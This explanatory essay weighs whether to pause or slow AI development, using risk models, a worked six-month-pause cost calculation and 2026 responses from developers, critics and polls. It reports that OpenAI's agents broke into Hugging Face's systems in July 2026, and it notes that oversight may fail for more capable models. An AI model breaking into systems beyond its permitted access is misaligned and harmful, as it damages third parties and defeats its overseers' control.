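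Discounting future lives can bring the impersonal view's conclusions close to those of the person-affecting view. At 3% a year, a life lived a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as one lived today. Many philosophers see no good reason why a person's date of birth should matter this much. A smaller discount for the chance that humanity will no longer exist by then is easier to defend.

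Caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. Jones considers an AI that brings unlimited wealth at once, and assumes a curvature of 2. When he lowers the discount rate to give future generations more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this increase holds only if the AI is available now or never. If future people can get the same medicine after a delay, they lose almost nothing by waiting.

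### Precaution

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and the estimates for AI are poor. The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions without good estimates. In the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, this supports spending on safety before anyone has proved that the danger is real. It does not require a pause, since someone still has to show that a pause is cost-effective.

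Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The 2023 letter did this by demanding safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong precaution forbids every option, because doing nothing is often dangerous too. It would forbid building superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and also forbid delay, because people would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom makes much the same point with his comparison to surgery.

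A defender of precaution can answer that a delay is reversible and extinction is not, which is true for humanity but not for people who die during the delay. If the worst outcome is that everyone now alive dies, Bostrom can say that this will happen without superintelligence anyway, only later. Waiting looks much safer if the worst outcome is the end of humanity. Precaution therefore still requires a choice between these two views of the worst outcome, but it gives a reason to avoid extinction even when nobody can say how likely it is.

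### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it reckless to publish the calculation for existing people and leave the one for future generations until later. He worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice. He does not accept every claim about the far future, and wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking the 2013 claim literally.

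Häggström also objects that the paper counts well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey result, but few people seem likely to accept a 97% chance. People alive today want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and some do not want to live for centuries.

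The paper does consider people's concern for their families. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren might want an earlier one for their grandparents, so Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. This leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which has no counterpart favoring an earlier launch. Bostrom has told critics that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but that it might be one party in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share influence over a decision. He also thinks governments act more like representatives of their present citizens than of all possible future people. He may be right, but governments also plan for nuclear waste over centuries, so they give later generations some weight.

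Another objection is that the model gives a 97% chance that everyone dies the same score as certainly killing 97% of people and giving the rest 1,400 years of life each. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and many would consider the first even worse, because humanity would probably end. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own work. Bostrom replies that his simplest model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The 97% figure is therefore a poor argument against a pause, even for people who share his ethical views.

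His main calculations also assume that people have no other way to live very long lives. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life to 200 years, the limit would fall from 97% to 86%. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 24. He agrees that such medical progress would justify a longer delay, but notes that it has been slow so far. The models leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Including them would make an early launch less attractive.

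Consent is a separate problem because, unlike patients who decide whether to have surgery, most of the people whom superintelligence might kill have not been asked. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The 2025 superintelligence statement similarly makes strong public support a condition.

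A majority can't consent for everyone, least of all for children and people not yet born. A pause also affects people without their agreement, including patients who would gladly take the risk. But patients who miss a future cure because of a pause die of a disease they already have, while a failed launch also kills healthy people. Most of us think exposing someone to a new danger needs more justification than failing to rescue them. A vote would not remove this difference, but it would at least stop a few company executives from deciding for everybody.

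### How each assumption moves the answer

| Assumption | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds more years to life | Higher acceptable risk | From 33% if it adds 20 years to 97% if people live 1,400 |
| Extra consumption loses its value faster | Lower acceptable risk | From 35% to 4.9% in Jones's second model |
| A year of life is worth more consumption | Lower acceptable risk | From 16% to 0.28% in Growiec and Prettner's model |
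| Later years count for less | Lower acceptable risk if the main benefit is long life | From 97% to 44% at a discount rate of 3% |
| The AI can become safer later | Waiting can be best even below the limit | A 50% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of 9.4 years |
| Future people count | Longer wait | From 9.4 to 40 years in the same case |
| Other medicine greatly extends life | Longer wait | From 9.4 to about 24 years in the same case |
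| The old and sick get extra weight | Shorter wait | About four months for someone with 10 years left |
| Other threats to humanity's survival are greater | Shorter wait if AI would remove them | With ten times Ord's estimate, 19 years instead of 40 |
| Those at risk must consent | No launch until enough people agree | A majority of the world's population, in Häggström's proposal |

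## Put the numbers together: a six-month pause worked through

This example uses the United States because it has good data on population and deaths, and an official government figure for the value of preventing a death. The calculation below shows how much a six-month capability pause would have to lower the probability of everyone's death to be worthwhile. It counts only people now living in the country and gives every life the same value.

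### The value of a statistical life

To weigh lost benefits against lost lives, we need to put a price on risk. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own chance of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life would then be $14.2 million, which is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table now runs to 2025. The department starts from an estimate of $9.1 million for 2012 and adjusts it for changes in prices and real incomes.

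The estimates come mainly from wages, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Employers have to pay more for dangerous jobs, and the extra pay shows how much workers want in return for the extra risk. The $14.2 million figure applies to small risks spread over many people and doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that amount.

| Input | Value | Kind |
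|---|---|---|
| US population, July 2025 | 341.8 million | Measured |
| Deaths in six months (half of the total for 2025) | 1.55 million | Measured, provisional |
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | Measured indirectly, then adjusted by formula |
| Consumer surplus lost to the delay | $50 billion | Assumed |
| Deaths that stronger models would prevent | None, 1% or nearly all | Assumed |
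| Probability of catastrophe without a pause | 5% | Forecast, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers |

The population figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), and the figure for deaths comes from Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson's *Mortality in the United States* (2026).

The $50 billion figure could be too high or too low. It is roughly half of the $97 billion that Americans gained from generative AI in 2024, so it represents the cost of six months without any chatbots, which is more than a capability pause would take away. But the surplus grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, and all the growth required better models, a six-month delay would cost $50 billion within about 21 months and $160 billion within five years.

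### Three cases

The break-even risk reduction is the total cost of the pause divided by the value of the lives at stake. Write S for the lost surplus, d for the lives lost to the delay, N for the population and V for the value of a statistical life. Then

break-even = (S + d × V) / (N × V) = S / (N × V) + d / N.

N × V is about $4,850 trillion, roughly 160 times the country's annual output. Nobody could pay that much, so the figure is meaningful only when multiplied by a small probability.

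| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths that stronger models would prevent | None | 1% | Nearly all |
| Lives lost to a six-month delay | 0 | 15,500 | 1.55 million |
| Total cost | $50 billion | $270 billion | $22 trillion |
| Break-even risk reduction | 1 in 97,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 220 |
| The same in percentage points | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.45 |
| Share of a 5% risk | 0.02% | 0.11% | 9% |

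In Case A the pause costs each American $146. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a person would pay $146 to avoid a 1 in 97,000 chance of death, so the pause is worth it if it removes at least that much risk for each person.

Case B adds lives to the calculation. If stronger models would eventually lower deaths by 1%, a six-month pause delays that improvement by six months, whenever it was due. One percent is modest by recent standards. Ahmad and colleagues report that the age-adjusted death rate fell by 4.6% in 2025 alone, although part of that drop may come from a change in how the government estimates population. A 1% improvement, or about 31,000 deaths a year, would also be hard to see because the annual total already varies from year to year. It fell by 18,298 in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Statistics (2026), and rose by about 22,000 in 2025.

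More than half of the people who died in 2025 were 75 or older. Someone who counts years of life instead of lives would therefore count the delay in Case B as a smaller loss. If the people saved would have lived another 10 years on average, and the average American has 40 left, the break-even falls to about 1 in 46,000.

Case C uses Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence would nearly end death from disease and aging. Almost all of the cost is now lost lives, so the value of a statistical life cancels out. The break-even is then roughly the share of Americans who die in six months, about 1 in 221, and the lost surplus hardly changes it. This calculation sets mortality after a successful launch at zero. Using Bostrom's own figure of 0.07% a year moves the break-even only to about 1 in 240.

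The exact year of the data doesn't matter much. With round figures of 335 million people and $13 million per life, the three results are 1 in 87,000, 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 215.

Timing can matter more. Shulman and Thornley made a similar calculation for a $400 billion package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assumed it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade, and valued this reduction at $1.27 trillion. They then discounted that value at 7% a year, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, which left $646 billion. The same discount would change Case A's figure from 1 in 97,000 to 1 in 49,000 if the catastrophe was ten years away and the costs came immediately.

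### How much of a 5% risk the pause has to remove

In Case A, a pause would have to remove only one part in 4,900 of a 5% risk, and in Case B one part in 900. Almost any useful safety work would do that. In Case C, it would have to remove about a tenth of the risk, lowering it from 5% to about 4.55%. Safety research would then have to lower the risk by about 1.6% for each month of the pause. Gan inferred a figure of 8.3% a month from the AI Futures Project's opinions.

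The required share also depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 1%, a pause in Case C has to remove 45% of it. If the risk is below 0.45%, even a pause that made AI completely safe would cost too many lives. (The 5% in the survey also includes permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so the chance of everyone's death is presumably somewhat lower.)

### When the pause adds risk

Everything so far assumes that a pause only removes danger. If it also adds some, the condition becomes

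risk removed − risk added > break-even.

If six months of safety work removes 0.03 percentage points of risk, that is about 29 times what Case A requires. But Toby Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI add up to about 0.08 points a year, and if stronger AI would have ended those dangers, a six-month delay adds 0.04 points. The pause would then raise total risk by 0.01 points. At $4,850 trillion, that increase costs $485 billion, nearly ten times the lost surplus.

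With the extra 0.04 points, the gross reduction a pause must achieve rises from 1 in 97,000 to about 1 in 2,400 in Case A, and from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 2,200 in Case B. In Case C it rises only from 1 in 220 to 1 in 203. But if a pause in Case C was only just worthwhile, even a small added risk can reverse the result. For example, a pause that removes 0.6 points and adds 0.2 achieves a net reduction of 0.4, which is less than the 0.45 it needs.

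In Cases A and B the cost is so low that the decision depends almost entirely on whether the pause makes a catastrophe more or less likely, which is what people disagree about. In Gan's takeoff scenario, the compute overhang alone can shift the risk by a few percentage points in either direction. A six-month pause also takes six months off any lead over a rival, because the company's next advance comes six months late, even if the company later makes up much of the lost time. An error of one percentage point in estimating these effects matters almost a thousand times as much as the $50 billion.

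### The pause requested in March 2023

If the pause proposed in the 2023 letter had started on the letter's date, March 22, and lasted the minimum six months, it would have ended on September 22, 2023.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The first model clearly above that was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵. The database *Compute-intensive models* dates it to December 6, 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4's release. (Epoch puts GPT-4 Turbo at 2.2 × 10²⁵, but inferred that from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.) The first known model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, with about 22 times GPT-4's compute.

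The pause would probably have affected Google most. AIwire (2023) reported that Google's chief executive said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, so a pause might have delayed Gemini's announcement from December to the following June. OpenAI had less to stop, since Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to Gizmodo.

By July 2026, the pause would have cost at most about $92 billion, or half of $183 billion. This assumes that all of today's consumer surplus depends on models trained after GPT-4, and that the world would still be six months behind. At that cost, the break-even is about 1 in 49,000, using the 2023 population and that year's official value of $13.2 million per life. The true cost would probably have been much lower, since many people were only starting to use the models that already existed. In a small survey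 by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in December 2024, the median user would have given up AI for a month for 52 cents.

Case B does not seem to apply yet. Nothing suggests that language models have lowered American deaths by 1%. Most drugs found by a delayed model would still be in trials, so any deaths caused by the delay would come later.

The other side of the comparison is what people would have done with the six months. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for shared safety rules and for developers to make existing models more accurate, more robust and easier to interpret. It also called for work on new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for AI output, certification, legal liability and public money for safety research. Researchers could have used GPT-4 for much of the technical work.

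Institutions moved more slowly than the letter's timetable called for. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, lists the main advances of the first year: President Biden's executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. All three came without a pause, and after September 22. Shared rules with independent audits were still missing, so a six-month pause would probably have ended before they were ready.

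A pause in 2023 would have sacrificed little, and the wait itself would have been fairly safe with a model as weak as GPT-4. A very small reduction in risk would have been enough to pass the test of Case A. It is hard to say whether the pause would have achieved even that, because the technical lessons might not have carried over to today's models, and the unused chips might have made the next advance faster.

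The absence of a catastrophe since then settles very little. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that three years after the letter "humans are still around". Suppose someone in 2023 thought two views equally likely, that the risk of extinction by 2026 was 5% or that it was zero. Survival was likely on both views, so it should lower their confidence in the first only from 50% to 49%. If the first view had put the risk at 90%, their confidence in it would fall from 50% to 9%. The signatories were also worried about later models, which a pause in 2023 was supposed to make safer.

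### Common errors

The easiest way to misuse this method is to multiply a tiny, guessed probability by an enormous value. On these numbers, a letter to a senator that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth $4.85 million. A letter arguing the opposite is worth just as much if its author makes the same guess, and nobody can tell a benefit of one in a billion from a harm of the same size.

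Shulman and Thornley suggest picturing a huge collection of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and considering in what fraction of them a policy would prevent a catastrophe. Their package needs to do so in one world in 1,000, and Case A in one in 97,000. No one can judge so small a fraction directly, so a supporter of the pause should describe how it would prevent a catastrophe and defend a larger fraction. Prices for risk also stop making sense if people apply them to one project after another. This method values a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points at $4.85 trillion, and paying that much for each of seven such cuts would cost more than a year's GDP.

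Someone could also repeat the argument every six months. If each new pause were sure to remove another 1 in 97,000, a 5% risk would justify about 4,850 pauses in a row, or more than 2,400 years of delay. Each extension needs its own estimate because the easiest safety gains come first and the remaining risk shrinks. In Case C, suppose every pause removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first pause cuts a 5% risk by 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the 0.454 needed to break even. The second cuts it by 0.45 points, which is slightly too little. In Case A, the same assumption would justify 59 pauses, or nearly 30 years, but by then it would be absurd to keep assuming that stronger models would have saved no lives.

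People usually double count when they add estimates from different studies. For example, the $50 billion in Case A overlaps with the $450 billion a year implied by the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast. Adding half of that $450 billion to the $50 billion would change the break-even from 1 in 97,000 to about 1 in 18,000. People can make the same mistake when they value lives. The value of a statistical life already covers what people expect to enjoy by staying alive, including what they would buy, so adding the spending lost when they die would count it twice.

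Finally, a forecast can look like a measurement once it is in a table. Multiplying the recorded deaths by 1% gives 15,473 lives for Case B. That figure is less precise than its five digits suggest, because the government counts deaths carefully but the 1% is an assumption. This assumption accounts for four fifths of the total estimated loss. If stronger models would prevent 0.1% of deaths, the break-even is about 1 in 67,000, and if they would prevent 5%, it is about 1 in 4,200. Using the deaths of 2024 instead of 2025 changes the break-even by less than 1%.

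## Judge the comparisons made by developers and critics

Public arguments about a pause rarely come with a calculation. Most speakers name one benefit or one danger and leave out the rest of the comparison. Five questions help to fill in what is missing:

- Which pause does the speaker mean? An objection to one country stopping may not apply to a slowdown everywhere.
- Compared with what? The alternative could be full speed, new laws or a much longer halt.
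- Whose benefits count? Subscribers, shareholders and patients would lose different things from a delay.
- Which harms count? A pause on stronger models does little about the harm that existing ones do.
- What does the speaker stand to gain? An interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence.

### Replies to the 2023 letter

Bill Gates told Reuters in early April 2023 that asking one group to pause would not solve the challenges. He saw huge benefits in AI, doubted that every country would agree to stop, and wanted people to identify the problem areas instead.

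Gates's strongest argument is his doubt about participation, because a pause that only careful developers observe may achieve little. But the letter asked all laboratories to stop, not just one group. A pause could also be worthwhile without solving the problem, and it would only delay the huge benefits he describes. Gates co-founded Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but he also runs a foundation that hoped to use AI to improve health in poor countries, so his optimism was not only commercial.

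Sam Altman said at an MIT event that April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He agreed that safety required more caution, but said OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out. This answers the first question well, because connecting an existing model to other software can make it more dangerous without any new training, and the letter would have allowed that. Altman's own interest is less clear than it seems, because OpenAI was not training GPT-5. A pause would have set it back little at first, and competitors could have caught up with GPT-4 but not passed it.

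Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Time, 2023) that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centers that broke the rules. Six months is very short compared with that, but he thought it was better than no pause, so he and the signatories disagreed about how much to restrict development, not whether to restrict it.

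Yudkowsky accepted that enforcing a ban might bring some risk of nuclear war. Whether that risk is worth taking depends almost entirely on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a ban removed all of the danger from AI but created a 6% chance of an equally terrible war. Someone who puts the AI risk at 95% should support the ban, and someone who puts it at 5% should not.

Some researchers cited in the letter objected to its choice of harms. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), an early critique of large language models. According to Reuters, they accused the letter's writers of "fearmongering and AI hype" and said that a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse distracted people from what companies were already doing. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut agreed with parts of the letter, but she argued in her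 own research that existing AI could worsen the risks of nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

These critics were right that a capability pause does not address most present harms. If existing models can contribute to a catastrophe, as Dori-Hacohen argued, a pause on stronger models also leaves part of that danger in place. But neither point shows that the danger from stronger models is small. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, defended the letter by arguing that unlikely events with devastating consequences deserve attention. The letter also mentioned a present harm, warning that AI could flood the internet with "propaganda and untruth".

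Some harms that were once hypothetical have since occurred too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist when she criticized the letter.

### Slowing down but not pausing

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed this.

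These are good reasons not to give up on AI, but they are weaker against a temporary pause. The first reason applies if democracies pause alone, but not if China pauses too. The second counts only while the delay lasts. If safe AI is possible but difficult, the third is a reason to take more time. The slowdown that Amodei supports could also postpone benefits as much as a pause he rejects, if it lasted long enough. But a slowdown has practical advantages, since safety researchers keep getting better models to study and companies are more likely to agree to it.

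Amodei says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and that the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it". Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei has to believe that good procedures and moderate caution will be enough, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy.

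Mowshowitz is a little unfair about the benefits, which Amodei has defended at length in other essays. Mowshowitz's argument about control is stronger. Safeguards that work on current models may not work on models more capable than the people overseeing them. To show that the risk can become very small, Amodei would have to estimate p₁ in the formula, the danger that remains after each precaution.

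Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible and to get competitors to copy them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to get the job, which could mislead other companies about its importance.

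His main objection is that Anthropic also encourages everyone to build superintelligence faster. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic therefore makes the world safer only if the precautions it spreads remove more danger than the extra speed adds, and nobody has measured either effect.

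Altman now comes closest to stating the full comparison between slowing down and continuing at full speed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He says that monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, have "significant costs", and that pacing will be "well worth this cost". But he does not say how large the costs are or how much danger the money and time would remove, so he could use the same argument to defend a delay of two weeks or two years.

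### Leave it to liability and the market

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes a coordinated slowdown. He says every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, because it faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says each company should pace itself until it is confident that the market would appreciate what it releases. He argues that new laws are unnecessary because "the market forces are already there".

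The argument for self-restraint is strongest when the alternative is a slow, uniform rule written by people who know less about the models. A company can see its own test results and adjust within days. Liability also makes it pay for mistakes without anyone having to predict them, and no group of competitors gets to decide how fast the industry moves. Courts are slow, but they can do much to make companies pay for harms such as bad advice or copied songs.

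Liability works badly for a catastrophe because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1% risk of killing everyone in the United States. At the official value of a statistical life, the expected loss is about $48 trillion. The company's own expected loss is at most 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, about 2,400 times less. In practice it would be even smaller, because the victims would not be alive to sue. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough.

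Market forces are limited in a different way. Customers can refuse a product that harms them, but they have less reason to refuse one that harms others, and they can't refuse a model that isn't for sale. The main model in the July attack was for OpenAI's internal research, and Hugging Face suffered the damage.

Both men have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models, so it would probably lose orders if training slowed. Meta's models are not among the strongest, and a slowdown could make it harder to catch up. Still, leaders of both companies signed the White House accord less than two weeks after these statements. The companies accept outside audits, at least when the audits are voluntary and don't limit the speed of development.

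### The argument about China

President Trump objects that a slowdown would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, an article with the same title as the employees' letter, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The worry is reasonable if the United States stops alone for a long time, but less so for a short delay or an agreement that includes China.

His argument also assumes that the country that builds the strongest AI will control it. If it might not, building it first could leave that country worse off. Trump has not answered this objection in detail. He has called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" and attributed the opposition to "very negative forces".

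The Chinese government criticized the proposal for other reasons. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The criticism is partly justified, because Amodei asks for China's cooperation but also calls a Chinese lead a grave danger, supports export controls on chips, and promises to preserve America's lead. A country that is behind has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. But China also has an obvious interest in removing the controls, and its complaint doesn't address whether a race is dangerous.

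The White House has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed in his second essay. A hotline does not slow development, but both governments could use it when one of them loses control of a model.

John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that until both powers negotiate, restrictions by individual companies or countries will have trouble lasting. He compares this to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually forced rivals to discuss limits. The comparison supports starting talks early more than it supports giving up on a slowdown.

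### Who changed position

| | In 2023 | In 2026 | Reasons given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Found the letter imprecise, but wanted more caution | Supports slower progress, not a halt | Society needs time to protect itself from new capabilities |
| Amodei | Did not sign; says a pause made little sense then | Supports slowing, rejects a pause | AI is speeding up its own development, and the July attack showed what current agents can do |
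| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Calls the direction of Amodei's plan correct | This is a "critical moment" |
| Musk | Signed | "Dario is right" | Says he has been sounding the alarm for a long time |

Altman and Amodei have changed their positions less than the headlines about a slowdown suggest. Both still want to train stronger models, and neither has endorsed a general pause like the one the 2023 letter requested. They cite events after 2023, so changing their minds doesn't mean they were wrong before. Amodei said in September that two developments in the previous few months had convinced him, and people can check both.

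Musk's statements have changed least, but he founded xAI in the month of the letter, and the company went on to train models with far more compute than GPT-4 without waiting for the pause he had asked for. Yudkowsky's institute still supports a long halt.

### Do the leading companies want to protect their position?

Some people suspect that leading AI companies want a slowdown to keep their lead. This suspicion dates back to at least 2023, when Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, denied that the institute's open letter calling for a pause was an attempt by Elon Musk to slow his competitors. Reuters reported that most of the institute's money came from Musk's foundation, but Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

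A leading company could profit from a slowdown in at least two ways. If all companies slow down together, each spends less on competing and the leader stays ahead. Safety rules can also cost its smaller competitors a larger share of their revenue. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for outside evaluators, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

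The leaders' own proposals partly support the suspicion. Amodei promised in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund. Musk thinks competitors should test each other's new models for a week or two before release. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supports deliberate pacing but warns that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". His warning is sound, although Microsoft itself would like a say.

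There is also good evidence against the charge. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* points out that slowing down runs counter to the companies' business goals. Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the July attack. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, however, says the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes had no choice.

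Amodei also opposes any weakening of liability and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for one lenient federal law that overrode state laws. Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". Giving up his job to say this suggests that he believes it, though it doesn't show that he is right.

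The motives are probably mixed, and the details of a rule are easier to judge. A rule that applies only to frontier models puts most of the burden on the leading developers, while a license that every developer needs would protect them from competition. It also matters whether the evaluators answer to the public or to the companies that pay them.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say the agreement largely took shape on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. They argue that a slower pace gives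 subscribers less for their money, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

The companies had not commented by the day after the filing, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December. It would have to decide, among other things, whether four public statements amount to an agreement. A company can legally slow down by itself, as Anthropic has, but competitors who agree on how fast to improve their products may be breaking the law. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed "working through", which suggests that the companies had not yet settled any terms.

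The plaintiffs are right that a slowdown costs consumers something, but their lawsuit leaves out that it may also make consumers safer. Suppose a subscription is worth $30 a month to its user, and better models would raise that steadily to $42 over a year. At three quarters of normal speed, it would reach only $39, and the user would lose about $18 over the year. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the added safety would be worth the same $18 if the slowdown lowered the user's own chance of dying by about 1 in 790,000.

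A court may also disregard the safety benefits of an agreement between developers to pause. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. Judges mainly consider how an agreement affects competition, so they could find a pause illegal even if it made people safer overall.

The plaintiffs do not object to AI regulation or to the companies' asking for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. The dispute is over who may decide on a slowdown, since one ordered by Congress would harm his clients just as much.

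Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin the work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would grant the most powerful companies in history such an exemption, because they could use it to collude. If the government doesn't grant a waiver, companies may cite the lawsuit as a reason not to coordinate, and for some of them it will also be an excuse.

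### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.9 percentage points.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Of the respondents, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. On this point, most of the public agrees with Amodei and Altman rather than Huang and Zuckerberg. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require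 companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down.

The public does not support a delay for the same reasons as the executives, though. Amodei and Altman expect enormous benefits and think a delay is justified even though it would postpone them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% think the opposite. Someone who expects net harm expects to lose nothing from a delay, so their support for one is little evidence of how much benefit people would give up for safety.

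Most comparisons of catastrophe with benefit also give jobs less weight than the public does. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many think the same about keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to AI. A pause would postpone such losses, but a calculation that counts only consumer surplus and deaths leaves them out.

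Ordinary dangers and extreme ones do not seem to compete for people's attention as much as the critics of 2023 feared. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet when asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. (Being "somewhat concerned" can mean almost any probability, so the 73% can't serve as an estimate of the risk.)

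Most people do not trust AI companies to weigh the risks against the benefits. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Politicians are hardly more trusted. Only 31% approve of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trust neither party to do a good job.

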